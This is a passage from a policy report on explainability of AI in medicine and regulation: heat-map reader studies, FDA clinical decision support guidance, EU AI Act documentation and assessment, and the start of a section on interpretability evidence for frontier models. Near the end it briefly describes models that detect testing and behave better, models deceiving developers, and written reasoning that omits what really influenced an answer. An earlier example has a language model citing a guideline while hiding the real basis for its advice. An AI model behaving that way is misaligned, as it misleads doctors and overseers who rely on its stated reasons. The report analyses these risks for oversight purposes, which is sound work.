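An imperfect heat map might still be useful if it helps clinicians notice the software's errors. Sarah Jabbour and colleagues tested this in a randomised study published in *JAMA* in 2023. They recruited 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states. The clinicians read descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure, viewed their chest X-rays, and judged whether the cause was pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease.

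The clinicians judged the first two patients without help. For six others they saw an AI model's predictions, and half of the clinicians also saw heat maps. Three of the six predictions came from a model that the researchers had deliberately biased. One version rated pneumonia as highly likely in anyone aged 80 or over. The heat maps for the biased predictions highlighted areas with little relevance to the diagnosis, so an attentive clinician could have spotted the problem.

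| | Change from unaided accuracy of 73.0% |
|---|---|
| Standard AI | +2.9 points |
| Standard AI with heat maps | +4.4 points |
| Biased AI | −11.3 points |
| Biased AI with heat maps | −9.1 points |

The biased model did far more harm than the standard model did good, and the heat maps reduced that harm by only about two points. This reduction was not statistically significant. The confidence interval ran from 2.7 points worse to 7.2 points better, so a moderate benefit is possible, but heat maps are very unlikely to undo most of the harm.

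The clinicians were not radiologists, and they were answering an online survey rather than treating patients. Radiologists might be quicker to notice a heat map in an absurd place. But the researchers used quite crude biases, and a real model's bias could be harder to see.

Later work suggests that explanations can make people more willing to accept advice whether or not it is right. In *Care to Explain?* (2024), Drew Prinster and colleagues gave 220 physicians chest X-rays with advice from a simulated AI system, which either marked the relevant part of the image or compared the image with typical examples. When the advice was correct, physicians who saw marks were right 92.8% of the time and those who saw examples 85.3%. When it was wrong, accuracy was 23.6% with marks and 26.1% with examples. Physicians were also quicker to trust advice that came with marks, even when it was wrong.

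*Which explanations do clinicians prefer?* (2025) uses the term "white box paradox" for the way a persuasive explanation can lead people to trust bad advice. A device maker that measured only whether clinicians trusted its heat maps could therefore mistake a harmful feature for a helpful one.

Some results are more favourable. *Explainable active reinforcement deep learning improves lung cancer detection from CT images* (2026) reports that three radiologists' accuracy on 912 CT images rose from 96.7% to 99.9% when they saw Grad-CAM heat maps, and that they read about 25% faster. They always read the images without heat maps first, so some of the gain may have come from seeing the same images a second time. The study also did not test what happened when the model was biased.

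### The "false hope" dispute

In 2021 Marzyeh Ghassemi, Luke Oakden-Rayner and Andrew Beam argued in *The Lancet Digital Health* that explainable AI offered medicine a "false hope", because current methods were unlikely to help clinicians with decisions about individual patients. A heat map shows which parts of an image influenced a model's output but not which features in those parts mattered, so the clinician has to infer them. If the bright area covers the diseased part of a lung, she will probably assume that the model used the same signs she did, and she may be wrong.

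They proposed relying on thorough validation instead, including tests on different groups of patients. Doctors already prescribe some drugs without fully understanding how they work, because trials have shown that the drugs are effective. The three did think explanations could help developers find faults. That same year, Alex DeGrave, Joseph Janizek and Su-In Lee used heat maps and other methods to show that models for detecting COVID-19 relied partly on irrelevant details, such as text markers on the X-rays.

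Sandeep Reddy replied in the same journal that clinicians need explanations to trust AI and take responsibility for using it, so weak methods are a reason to develop better ones. Julia Amann and colleagues took a middle position in 2022, arguing that an explanation's value depends on who will use the system, what part the system plays in the decision and how well its developers have validated it.

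Amann and her colleagues considered Danish software that analyses emergency calls for signs of cardiac arrest. In a randomised trial, the software recognised more cardiac arrests than dispatchers did by themselves. But dispatchers who received its alerts recognised 93.1% of cases, compared with 90.5% for those who did not, a difference that was not statistically significant. An accurate system can fail to help if people don't act on its alerts. The trial did not test whether an explanation would have persuaded dispatchers to act, and a dispatcher with seconds to decide might not have had time to read one.

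The comparison with drugs also depends on evidence that most devices lack, since drug trials usually measure what happens to patients. *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* found that any details of a study's design were reported for only 53.3% of 691 cleared AI devices, and a randomised trial for six. Abulibdeh, Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues (2026) give an even lower figure in their title, *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*. For most products, a clinician who ignored heat maps and relied on validation would be relying on tests of accuracy, with no direct evidence that patients did better.

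Even so, Ghassemi and her colleagues seem to be right about heat maps. The experiments published since 2021 mostly support them, and their critics have not produced a heat map that reliably helps clinicians spot a bad prediction. The Ghassemi group's argument is weaker against outputs that clinicians can check themselves. A clinician can measure a mass that the software reports as 14 mm across, or look for a fracture inside a box, without knowing anything about the network. People in Prinster's study did not always check the marks, although they could have.

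In interviews for *Expert Perspectives on Transparency and Trust in AI-Based Clinical Decision Support Systems* (2026), radiologists named heat maps and confidence levels as the most essential features of software for reading chest X-rays. One said that the heat map "helps boost my confidence", but that confidence helps only if the software is right. A company that already runs a reader study for the FDA could test whether its heat map does more than raise confidence. It would need to add a group of clinicians who see the software's answers without the heat map, and to include enough cases where the software is wrong.

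## Software whose basis a clinician can review

Unlike a program that reads scans, a program that recommends a treatment may not be a medical device under US law if it lets the doctor review the basis for the recommendation herself. In that case, its maker can sell it without FDA clearance.

### The four criteria

Congress created this exemption in the 21st Century Cures Act of December 2016, which added section 520(o) to the Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act. Lawyers call the programs it covers clinical decision support software. The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) quotes the four criteria, all of which a program must meet. In simpler words, its maker must intend it to:

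1. avoid acquiring, processing or analysing medical images, signals from laboratory test devices, or patterns or signals from equipment such as heart monitors
2. display, analyse or print medical information, such as a patient's records or clinical guidelines
3. support or provide recommendations to a health care professional about preventing, diagnosing or treating a disease
4. enable that professional to independently review the basis for the recommendations, so that she does not rely primarily on them when she diagnoses or treats a patient

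The first criterion excludes all software that reads scans, however well its results are explained, but it allows software that works from the radiologist's written report. Similarly, the FDA treats a single laboratory blood glucose result as medical information but continuous glucose monitor readings as a pattern, so software that analyses those readings is a device. The third criterion excludes software that advises patients or their carers.

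Only the fourth criterion is about explanation. Congress described what the professional must be able to do and left the method open.

### What the FDA recommends disclosing

The FDA revised its guidance on the exemption on 6 January 2026 and reissued it on 29 January with a minor correction. The guidance is not binding, and a maker can use any other approach that lets a professional review the basis. To meet the fourth criterion, the FDA recommends providing:

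- the intended use, the intended users and the patients the software is for
- the medical information it needs as input, with instructions on how to obtain it, why it is relevant and how good it must be
- a plain-language description of how the developers built and validated the algorithm, including their general approach, the data they relied on and the results of clinical studies
- relevant facts about the individual patient, along with anything unknown, such as missing or corrupted data

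The description of the data should let a doctor judge whether the data represent patients like hers and whether the developers kept separate data for validation. The study results should show her where the software might perform badly, for example in a group nobody tested it on.

The FDA asks for plain-language background on the underlying sources "regardless of the complexity of the software and whether or not it is proprietary", so a maker can't withhold the basis as a trade secret and still expect the exemption. But the FDA does not set a minimum accuracy for the algorithm. A program with mediocre results could meet the fourth criterion if its maker reported them openly, while a very accurate program that nobody could explain would be regulated as a device.

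### Two lists of treatments

Two of the FDA's examples, one for cancer drugs and one for depression, are almost the same product. Each program takes a patient's diagnosis and demographics from her medical record, searches a database of clinical studies, and gives the doctor a ranked list of treatments.

| What the doctor gets | Cancer drugs | Depression treatments |
|---|---|---|
| Intended use, users and patients | Yes | Yes |
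| Enough time to review the studies | Yes | Yes |
| The patient information used | Yes | Yes |
| The full study reports | Clearly identified | Not available |
| The studies that best match this patient | Yes | No |
| Warnings from the drug labels | Yes | No |
| **FDA's view of the fourth criterion** | **Met** | **Not met** |

The cancer program is exempt if it also meets the other three criteria, and the depression program is a device.

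Suppose the patient is 80 and each program ranks a drug first because of a trial in which nearly everyone was under 60. With the cancer program, the doctor can see which studies best matched her patient, look up their participants' ages and decide to trust the ranking less. With the depression program, she knows the software considered her patient's age but can't tell how well the evidence applies to someone that old. The maker of the depression program could probably fix this without changing its algorithm, by supplying the reports, the closest matches and the warnings.

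### Changes since 2022

The 2026 guidance replaced a stricter version from 2022, which Innolitics' *FDA Guidance Clinical Decision Support Software* reproduces. In both versions, the FDA discusses automation bias, which it defines as people's tendency to rely too much on a suggestion from an automated system.

| | 2022 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| One recommendation instead of a list | A device | Still a device, but the FDA does not intend to enforce the rules if only one option is "clinically appropriate" and the software meets the other criteria |
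| Risk scores | A device | No general exclusion, and some longer-term scores are among the products the FDA does not intend to regulate |
| Time-critical decisions | Fail the third and fourth criteria | Fail the fourth criterion |
| Automation bias | Discussed mainly under the third criterion, with single outputs and urgency as causes | Discussed under the fourth criterion, with urgency as the cause |
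| Account of the algorithm | A summary of its "logic or methods" | A summary of the "general approach", which could include the logic or methods |

For example, a program might estimate someone's future risk of heart trouble from her weight, smoking history, blood pressure and a blood test. The FDA no longer intends to enforce device rules against such a program, but it still intends to enforce them if the program predicts her risk over the next 24 hours.

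Some lawyers had argued that the 2022 version went beyond the statute. King & Spalding's *FDA's Final Clinical Decision Support Guidance* objected that the third criterion requires only that software support or provide recommendations, and does not exclude risk scores, urgent advice or single options. According to Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026), the chairman of the Senate health committee also criticized the 2022 version.

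The FDA gave these critics much of what they wanted in practice without fully accepting their reading of the law. Law firms have described the result in conflicting ways. McDermott's *FDA loosens the reins* tells clients that qualifying software with a single output "will be exempt from the medical device definition". An article in the National Law Review says that such software is officially still subject to device regulation, which the FDA has only chosen not to enforce. The second reading matches the FDA's text, and a maker that relied on the first could be unprepared if the agency decided to enforce the regulation.

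The limits of the new policy are also unclear. Arnold & Porter's *FDA Cuts Red Tape on Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) points out that the FDA does not define "clinically appropriate". Gonzalez and Newberger (2026), in *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood*, call the change to the third criterion "a bit confusing" and note that the FDA made it without seeking public comment.

The revision makes the fourth criterion more important. A doctor who sees five options has to compare them, which gives her some protection against accepting a bad one. If she sees only one, she has to rely much more on the stated basis to notice a mistake.

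### Neural networks with feature attributions

Gonzalez and Newberger write that the guidance does not specifically mention artificial intelligence. But the FDA includes "AI/ML techniques" among the general approaches that a maker might summarise, so it evidently does not think machine learning rules a product out.

The most relevant example is a program that uses a mammogram's written report and the rest of the patient's record to suggest follow-up options. Its developers trained it on 100,000 cases from 10 clinical sites. The FDA considers it a device for three reasons. The doctor can't tell which information the program takes from the record or the report. She doesn't know whether the developers validated it on separate data, or how the cases varied by site, breast density or ethnicity. She also can't see "the key variables that influenced the recommendations".

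A feature attribution method such as SHAP could help with the last of these problems. The screen might show that dense breast tissue and a sister's cancer contributed most to the suggestion of an extra ultrasound. The doctor could confirm both facts and consider whether they justified the scan. The maker could deal with the other two through ordinary documentation.

It is less certain that attributions would satisfy the FDA. The agency does not mention SHAP or similar methods in the guidance. It gives three examples of software that meets the fourth criterion, but does not describe any of them as machine learning. It also says that doctors benefit from understanding how the software applied its logic to the patient, for instance by matching the patient's data to the criteria in a guideline. An attribution shows how much each fact changed the result, but not the medical reason for it.

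Lawyers may ask for slightly more than the FDA does. The National Law Review's *FDA Clinical Decision Support Software Guidance Refresh* (2026) advises companies to make the software's "reasoning" clear enough for a clinician to evaluate. The statute and the FDA refer instead to the "basis" for a recommendation, which could include important inputs and good validation data even if nobody can trace how the software gets from the inputs to the recommendation.

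Whether a program is exempt would depend heavily on its inputs. The FDA expects doctors to understand what the information behind a recommendation means. In the heart-risk example, adding genetic data with no established relevance to the recommendation makes the program a device that the FDA would still regulate. A network that uses a dozen familiar facts and comes with detailed validation results would have a reasonable case for exemption. A network that uses thousands of items from a medical record would have a much weaker case, because a full list of them would cause the "information overload" that the FDA wants makers to avoid.

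### Language models that cite sources

The FDA does not mention language models in the guidance either, but one of its examples resembles a common use for them. The software drafts a summary of a radiologist's findings for the patient's report, including a specific diagnosis based on clinical guidelines. A professional then revises and finalises the summary. The FDA does not intend to enforce device rules against this product unless it also analyses the image, or bases the diagnosis on information that nobody can trace to well-understood and accepted sources. Hardian Health's *The FDA’s 2026 Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Guidance Update* suggests that some of the new examples might affect the use of language models for summaries.

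A language model that cites its sources could provide much of what the FDA recommends. In another of the agency's examples, a program lists treatments for kidney failure, identifies the guidelines it follows, shows how the patient's data match their criteria and points out missing information. A language model could write all of this, but its citations would have to be real, and the doctor would need to be able to open each source and see its date or version.

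The developer would find it harder to describe the model's data and validation. A company that builds its product on another company's model may not know what data that model was trained on. A general assistant that answers any medical question is also hard to validate, because each kind of question might need its own study. A tool that only matches kidney patients to a few guidelines would be much easier to test and explain.

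In August 2026 the FDA published a discussion paper asking for comments on generative AI. According to Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), one idea was that developers of general-purpose models could voluntarily give the agency files about them, which device makers could cite in their applications. This might help with device review, but it would not help software qualify for the exemption if the information never reached the doctor.

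Covington also notes that the FDA's *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* does not explain which generative AI functions count as devices. On its web page for the paper, the FDA says that the paper is not draft guidance and does not propose any change in policy. According to RAPS's *FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating GenAI devices*, the paper cites two studies that call generative AI too "broad, adaptive, and opaque" for the current device frameworks. The FDA did not adopt that view, but a company that claimed doctors could review the basis of its model's advice would have to answer it.

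### When the stated basis is not the real one

A doctor can review only the basis that the software shows her. Suppose a patient could take either of two blood pressure drugs, and a language model recommends the cheaper one because the medical record shows that the patient is uninsured. The model cites a current guideline that supports the drug. The doctor reads the guideline and agrees. She never learns that the recommendation was based on the patient's lack of insurance, and she might have preferred the other drug if she had known.

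This is less of a problem if the review is meant to check that the advice is medically sound. The doctor can do that by reading the guideline, however the software arrived at its answer. But she can't discover a hidden influence on the answer this way, or notice that the software ignored something important.

The FDA seems to want software to show the actual basis for its recommendations. It recommends that makers identify the inputs used to generate a recommendation, and it faulted the mammogram program for not showing which variables had influenced the result. Yet it does not recommend testing whether the stated basis is true. It says some developers may need usability testing, but this could easily show that doctors understand an explanation without showing that the explanation is accurate. The FDA's 2025 draft advice to test explanation displays applies to devices, so a maker whose software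 is exempt might never consult it.

Developers could test this themselves by deleting the patient's insurance status and checking whether the recommendation changes. They could also give the model an edited guideline that no longer supports the drug. If the model still recommended the drug and cited the guideline, the guideline was probably not the reason. If the recommendation changed, the guideline mattered in that case, although something else might have mattered too.

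### Over-reliance

The FDA describes two kinds of error that automation bias can cause. A doctor may follow bad advice, or she may fail to act because the software did not prompt her. The agency believes urgency makes automation bias worse, since the doctor has less time to consider other information, and it cites a 2004 aeronautics conference paper on time-critical decisions. Software that raises an alarm about sepsis is therefore a device even if its explanation is excellent. This seems right, because a doctor who has to act within minutes can't stop to read the studies behind an alert.

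Even a doctor with plenty of time may not read the cited sources. The fourth criterion depends on what the maker intends and what the software enables, so a program could meet it even if most doctors accepted its advice without opening a source. Citations could make doctors more likely to do this by suggesting that someone has already checked the answer. Similarly, marks on chest X-rays made physicians quicker to trust advice, even when it was wrong.

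In 2022 the FDA warned that people might be more likely to accept a single output without considering other information. It dropped the warning from the 2026 version without explaining why. Makers could measure the risk by adding wrong recommendations to their usability tests, each with a real citation that does not fit the patient, and counting how many the doctors reject.

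## Technical documentation under the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act leaves the method of explanation open, as does Congress's exemption for clinical software. The provider of a high-risk system must give its customers enough information to interpret the system's results and keep technical documentation for the authorities. It could try to meet these requirements with SHAP values, a heat map or a scorecard simple enough to read. In some cases, it might argue that individual results need no explanation.

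No authority has had to decide which explanation methods are good enough. The Act's high-risk rules apply from December 2027 at the earliest under *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, which amended the Act in July 2026. No method has therefore gone through a mandatory high-risk assessment, so a company that advertises its method as ready for the Act is describing only its own preparations.

### What the Act asks for

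Four parts of the Act concern explanations. The "deployer" in this table is the organisation that uses the system, such as a bank or a hospital.

| Provision | Who must act | For whom | What they must provide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Article 13 | Provider | Deployer | Instructions, and a system transparent enough for the deployer to interpret its outputs |
| Article 14 | Provider | The people overseeing the system | The means to interpret outputs correctly and to override them |
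| Article 11 and Annex IV | Provider | Authorities and notified bodies | Technical documentation, including the system's logic and design choices |
| Article 86 | Deployer | The person affected | The system's role in the decision, and the decision's main elements |

Articles 13 and 14 of the EU AI Act do not name any explanation technique. Article 13 requires the instructions for use to describe the system's ability to provide information that helps explain its output, but only "where applicable". Article 14 mentions interpretation tools as an example of what human overseers might use.

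The Act might not require a deployer to be told why the system produced a particular result. Suppose a bank buys a credit model that gives an applicant a score of 620, and the instructions give a default rate of about 6% for borrowers with that score. The loan officer can interpret the score, but she doesn't know why this applicant received it. Article 13 lists information for interpreting an output separately from information for explaining it, so lawmakers seem to have distinguished the two. A provider could therefore argue that a clear scale and accurate error rates are enough.

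That argument is weaker under Article 14. The people overseeing a system must be able, as far as is appropriate and proportionate, to notice when it malfunctions and decide when to disregard its output. A loan officer who sees only a credit score of 620 has little chance of noticing that the model has mistaken a repaid loan for a default. She would have a better chance if she also saw that a default had lowered the score most.

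Article 14 also requires providers to help overseers stay aware of automation bias. An explanation could worsen that bias, as the experiment by Prinster and colleagues with marked X-rays suggests. A provider that added similar marks to help with interpretation might need to show that the marks did not also encourage blind trust.

### What goes in the file

The European Commission's *Annex IV* lists what the technical documentation must contain. The provider has to describe the system's general logic, its main design choices and the reasons for them, what the system optimises for, and "the relevance of the different parameters". It must also assess which technical measures deployers need to interpret the outputs.

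In machine learning, "parameters" usually means the numbers a model learns in training. A neural network may have millions of them, few of which can be interpreted on their own. A provider would give an assessor more useful information by interpreting the word as inputs, such as income or missed payments. The provider could then average SHAP values over many applicants to show which inputs matter most overall.

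The provider must also record any trade-offs it made in choosing technical solutions to meet the Act's requirements. A company that chose a complex model over a readable scorecard should therefore explain why, including any transparency it gave up for accuracy. Annex IV does not require it to choose the scorecard, even if the two are equally accurate.

The file must include dated and signed test reports and the metrics that the provider used to measure accuracy, robustness and compliance with "other relevant requirements". If a provider relies on SHAP to satisfy Article 13, that last phrase arguably covers tests of SHAP's fidelity too. A provider that read it more narrowly could document the accuracy of its predictions at length while submitting almost nothing on whether its explanations are accurate.

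Small and medium-sized firms can submit less technical documentation, and the 2026 amendments extended this concession to somewhat larger firms, called small mid-caps. The Commission must create a simplified form for these companies, and notified bodies must accept it.

If a provider builds its system on another company's model, the two companies must agree in writing what information, technical access and help the supplier will give so that the provider can comply with the Act. Releasing a general-purpose model under an open-source licence does not exempt the supplier. The requirement should make it harder for a provider to blame its supplier for a missing explanation, although the Act does not say that the agreement must cover explanations of individual outputs.

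### A credit model assessed by its provider

Annex III of the Act lists credit scoring as a high-risk use. According to VDE, a German technical association, providers of most systems on that list assess their own compliance without a notified body.

Suppose a scoring company wants to sell a new model to banks in 2028. Under Annex VI, it checks that its quality management system complies with the Act. It then examines its own technical documentation to decide whether the model meets the requirements, including those in Articles 13 and 14. Finally, it checks that its design process and its plan for monitoring the model after sale match the documentation.

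The person who decides whether the explanations are good enough therefore works for the company selling the model. She might be rigorous, but no outsider has to agree with her before the first bank uses the model. If the documentation says that a SHAP tool produces four reasons for each refusal, she could confirm that it does without finding out whether those reasons are the right ones.

A bank considering the model may be the first outsider to examine its explanations, and it has good reason to be careful because its staff will have to use them. A national market surveillance authority, which polices products after they go on sale, could later ask for the technical documentation. Since the 2026 amendments, bodies that enforce equality and other fundamental rights can get documentation from that authority when they need it for their work. An equality body investigating a lender could therefore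 learn how the provider tested its explanations, even though no such body saw them before the model went on sale.

### A medical device examined by a notified body

AI that is a regulated product, or part of one, usually gets an outside assessment. For example, EU device law may require a notified body (an independent organisation designated to assess products) to examine software that draws boxes around suspected fractures on X-rays. If it does, the AI Act generally treats the software as high-risk.

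Under the amended Article 43, the company follows the procedure in device law, and the notified body checks the AI Act's requirements as part of the same assessment. The European Commission's *Annex VII* describes how a notified body examines a provider's quality management system and technical documentation. Several of its provisions also apply to devices, and these let the notified body ask for more evidence, run its own tests if the company's are unsatisfactory and, as a last resort, get access to the trained model.

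With that access, an assessor could check a heat map's fidelity by scrambling the model's learned values and seeing whether the map changes, but the Act does not require this. An assessor might instead accept a study showing that radiologists found more fractures with the software than without it.

A certificate would still be somewhat better evidence than an FDA clearance that someone had considered the explanation, because the notified body has to check transparency and human oversight, among other things. But the certificate would not show why the assessor accepted the software. She might have done so because its instructions were clear and its boxes were accurate, without judging whether the boxes explained anything.

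For the two products, the people who might look at an explanation are:

| Stage | Credit model | Fracture software |
|---|---|---|
| Before sale | The provider's own staff | The provider's staff, then a notified body |
| In use | A loan officer | A radiologist |
| After a decision | The applicant | The patient, if the hospital shows her |
| During an investigation | Market surveillance authorities, and rights bodies through them | The same |

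Device makers may not face all of these requirements, however. By 2 August 2027, the Commission must adopt further rules limiting the Act's requirements where product law already gives equal or better protection. These limits can apply to any of Articles 9 to 15, whose subjects include documentation, transparency and human oversight. If the Commission decided that the device rules on instructions for use already gave at least as much protection as Article 13, a notified body might never assess a heat map under that article.

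Lawmakers went further for machinery, such as industrial robots, and removed it from the products to which the Act's requirements apply directly. The Commission must instead write equivalent requirements into the machinery rules, and these must apply by 2 August 2028.

Notified bodies already approved under product law can assess the AI requirements if their existing approval covered certain competences, but they must apply for designation under the AI Act by 28 January 2028. They will use a new list of codes to specify which systems they are competent to assess, with separate codes for systems that process images, text or structured data, for generative AI, and for emerging technologies such as agents. No code covers expertise in explanation methods, so a hospital could not tell from a notified body's codes whether the body knew how to test one.

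### The applicant's right to an explanation

Article 86 of the EU AI Act gives someone affected by a decision the right to ask the deployer for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI system's role and the decision's main elements. The decision must have legal effects or affect her in a similarly significant way, and she must consider it harmful to her health, safety or fundamental rights. The right covers the systems listed in Annex III, except those for critical infrastructure, so a patient would have no such right over the fracture software unless it also fell under Annex III.

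A bank that refuses a loan has to explain the decision, even if another company built the model. The bank will depend heavily on the instructions the provider supplied under Article 13. If they describe only what each score means, the bank can tell the applicant that a low score led to the refusal, but it may struggle to say what lowered the score.

The phrase "main elements" in Article 86 resembles the American idea of principal reasons, but the article does not specify how many reasons to give or how to choose them. A bank could offer a short list of factors, a counterfactual or both.

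The Article 86 right applies only where EU law does not already provide one. An article published by AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme, argues that it may therefore add little in practice to the GDPR right to an explanation. This is probably true for most automated credit refusals. Article 86 could matter more when a person makes the real decision and treats the credit score as one consideration among several, because the GDPR right might not apply even though the bank used the system's output.

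The consumer organisation BEUC called for a right to explanation while lawmakers were debating the Act. BEUC's *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026) argues that explanations must let people challenge decisions effectively. By that standard, telling an applicant only that a bank used an AI score would not be enough, because the applicant would not know whether the bank had relied on a mistake.

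### When the rules apply

The amending regulation sets these dates:

| Date | What happens |
|---|---|
| 27 July 2026 | The amendments take effect |
| 1 August 2027 | Deadline for Commission guidelines on applying the Act alongside product law |
| 2 August 2027 | Deadline for the rules limiting overlap with product law, and for every member state to have a regulatory sandbox |
| 2 December 2027 | High-risk rules apply to Annex III systems, such as the credit model |
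| 28 January 2028 | Deadline for notified bodies approved under product law to apply for designation under the Act |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk rules apply to AI in regulated products, such as the fracture software |
| 2 August 2030 | Deadline for older high-risk systems intended for public authorities |

Many systems will not have to be assessed even after these dates. The Act covers a system that was on the market before the rules applied to it only if its design later changes significantly. According to the regulation's recitals, selling one unit before the rules apply also exempts later units of the same type and model. A company that launched a credit model in November 2027 could keep selling it for years without assessing it.

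Lenders regularly retrain their models, and the regulation does not specify whether that counts as a significant change in design. The provider of a new system can describe planned changes at its first assessment and avoid repeating the assessment for each one. An older system has had no first assessment, so its provider would have to decide for itself whether retraining had ended the exemption.

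Before the amendments, artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 86* gave the article's starting date as 2 August 2026. The European Union postponed three sections of Chapter III of the Act, but Article 86 is in Chapter IX, so read literally, its right to an explanation already applies. However, that right covers only high-risk systems, and the rules that classify a system as high-risk are among the parts postponed.

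A bank could therefore argue that it has no high-risk systems until December 2027. It could also argue that its current model is exempt because it was on the market before the high-risk rules applied, and that this exemption covers deployers as well as providers. Together these arguments seem stronger than the literal reading. An applicant who wants an explanation of a fully automated refusal today would be wiser to rely on the GDPR.

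### What the draft standards cover

Providers will probably look to the harmonised standards for the detail that the Act leaves out. CEN and CENELEC, two European standards bodies, are drafting them at the European Commission's request. Systems that meet the standards are presumed to comply with the Act, which the Commission says means that an authority with doubts about a system has to disprove its compliance. A vague standard on explanations could therefore protect a provider whose explanations are poor.

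In December 2025, the *Human oversight guideline* (2025) from AESIA, Spain's AI supervisor, still described a single draft standard on logging, transparency and human oversight. The drafters have since split it into three parts. The first, listed in iTeh Standards' *prEN 18229-1*, now covers only logging. StandICT.eu's *AI trustworthiness framework* describes the second, on transparency, as a set of concepts, requirements and guidance for organisations in any sector.

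The third part, on human oversight, was open for public comment until 7 October 2026. The contents list in DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026) includes a clause on helping overseers interpret outputs and another on training material for overseers, but no heading names an explanation technique. The clauses on interpretation take up about one page, compared with roughly two on remote biometric identification.

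One heading, "Testing for automation bias", is more promising. If the final standard required providers to test whether people followed wrong outputs, some persuasive but unhelpful displays would fail. Providers could use a test like the heat map experiment by Jabbour and colleagues to find these displays before the product reached a hospital.

Other documents are further along but would help less with explanations:

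- A standard on quality management, EN 18286, no longer has the "pr" that marks a draft, according to iTeh Standards' *Artificial intelligence*. It concerns how a provider runs its organisation.
- The European bodies have adopted an international list of terms and categories for describing transparency, shown in iTeh Standards' *EN ISO/IEC 12792:2025* (2025).
- ISO/IEC TS 6254 covers objectives and approaches for explaining machine-learning models. It appears among the standards to consider in Mishcon de Reya's *Principle 2 Appropriate Transparency and Explainability*, a law firm's guide.

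ISO/IEC TS 6254 is the most relevant of these, but following an international specification does not by itself give a provider the presumption of compliance. The provider could still cite it in its file. Where no harmonised standard exists, Annex IV requires a list of the other standards and specifications the provider applied. The citation might help an assessor, but the assessor would still have to decide whether the explanations worked.

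The Commission's guidelines on high-risk systems are also in draft, according to the law firm DAC Beachcroft. Its June 2026 code of practice on transparency covers the labelling of AI-generated content, not the reasons for a decision.

### What an assessor might check

Some authorities and researchers have tried to turn the Act into practical steps, which gives providers some idea of what to expect. AESIA has published guides to human oversight, technical documentation and conformity assessment. It presents them as recommendations until the harmonised standards are ready, so a provider that follows them cannot assume its explanations will be accepted.

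*Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act* (Buscemi, Deckenbrunnen and colleagues, 2025) provides the most concrete checks. It divides the Act's obligations into eleven groups and suggests ways to verify each one. For transparency, an assessor would check that the system provides understandable explanations using "recognised" techniques, such as feature attribution or a simpler model that imitates the original, and that heat maps highlight relevant parts of the input.

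Neither check would reliably catch a false explanation. LIME is a well-known technique, so it would probably pass the first despite its poor results on complex credit models. A heat map could pass the second by highlighting a tumour even if the model had relied on a text marker in the corner of the scan. The suggested checks for human oversight cover manual override and audit trails, but not whether the person in charge can interpret an output correctly.

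Buscemi and colleagues are trying out their list with the Swedish vehicle maker Scania, on a system that detects cyberattacks on a vehicle's internal network and shows engineers why it flagged an activity. This could be a good setting for testing explanations, because engineers can stage an attack and know what the system should have noticed. But it is a research exercise, so success would not mean that an authority had accepted the explanations.

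Regulatory sandboxes might produce better evidence of which explanations regulators accept. In these programmes, companies develop and test systems under an authority's supervision before putting them on the market. A provider could ask the authority whether its explanations would satisfy Article 13 and change them if not. If authorities published what they had asked for and why, other providers could use that information before their own assessments.

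### Whether the law should name a method

*Effective Implementation of Requirements for High-Risk AI Systems Under the AI Act* (2025), from the think tank CERRE, points out that the Act covers so many techniques and uses that useful general criteria are hard to write. A loan officer may need a list of factors, while a radiologist may need a measurement she can check. *Harmonised Standards for the European AI Act*, from the Commission's Joint Research Centre (JRC), expresses a similar doubt that standards could prescribe the right human oversight measures for every system.

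Research on explanation methods gives another reason to leave the choice open. LIME was already popular when the Commission proposed the Act in 2021. If lawmakers had required it, providers might now have to use it on complex models even where a better method was available. Requiring SHAP would have been safer but still too vague, because versions of SHAP differ so much in quality.

The opposing view is that an open rule gives providers too much discretion. Buscemi and colleagues warn that companies struggle to turn the Act's general duties into checks, and that countries are preparing unevenly. The problem is worse for credit models because the provider both chooses the explanation method and decides whether it is good enough, so it could choose whichever method made its model look most sensible.

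Some also doubt that people can oversee a system whose decisions nobody understands. In *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs*, an article from the privacy association IAPP, the researcher Cornelia Kutterer expects such oversight to be challenging. The article suggests that the Act may push developers to study the problem. That could happen, but a provider would have little reason to pay for this research if an assessor would accept a clear manual instead.

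CERRE and the JRC each propose an option between naming a method and leaving everything to the provider. CERRE recommends defining the main categories of information that deployers should receive. The JRC wants standards to set out how providers choose oversight measures and test whether they work, with human participants where necessary. The JRC's approach is more useful for explanations, because under CERRE's a provider could fill in every category with clear and complete information that was incorrect.

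A standard could require tests without naming an explanation method such as SHAP or Grad-CAM. For example, it might require credit providers to run FinRegLab's test of reversed refusals, and device makers to show clinicians some wrong results with and without the explanation.

The drafters would still have to choose the fidelity tests themselves. The measures that Shanklin and colleagues compared can give conflicting results, so a provider allowed to choose could pick the one its method passed.

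## Interpretability evidence for frontier models

The AI Act's high-risk rules cover systems that companies sell for a particular use, such as scoring loan applicants. With a frontier model, officials usually care less about why it gave one answer than about what it might do in situations nobody has tested. For example, they may want to know whether it would deceive its developer or help someone make a biological weapon.

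Developers mostly answer these questions by testing how the model behaves. This works badly if the model detects that it is being tested and behaves better than usual. Evidence from inside the model might reveal this, but the main frontier AI laws do not require developers to collect it. Courts that have ruled on what generative models contain also did not rely on it.

### Kinds of evidence

A model processes text in layers, and each layer produces a long list of numbers called activations. Most interpretability evidence starts from these numbers.

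| Evidence | What goes in | What comes out | How it can be wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written reasoning | The steps a model writes before its answer | A reader's judgement about whether they show, for instance, a plan to cheat | The model may leave out what actually influenced it |
| Probe | Activations | A score for one property, such as dishonesty | The probe may have learned to detect something else |
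| Features and circuits | Activations | A labelled list of active concepts and the links between them | The labels may be wrong and the list incomplete |
| Intervention | A model and a change to its activations | The difference in its behaviour | The change may have side effects |

Written reasoning, also called chain of thought, is strictly an output, but it belongs here because developers often use it to find out how a model reached an answer and because anyone can read it.

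### Written reasoning

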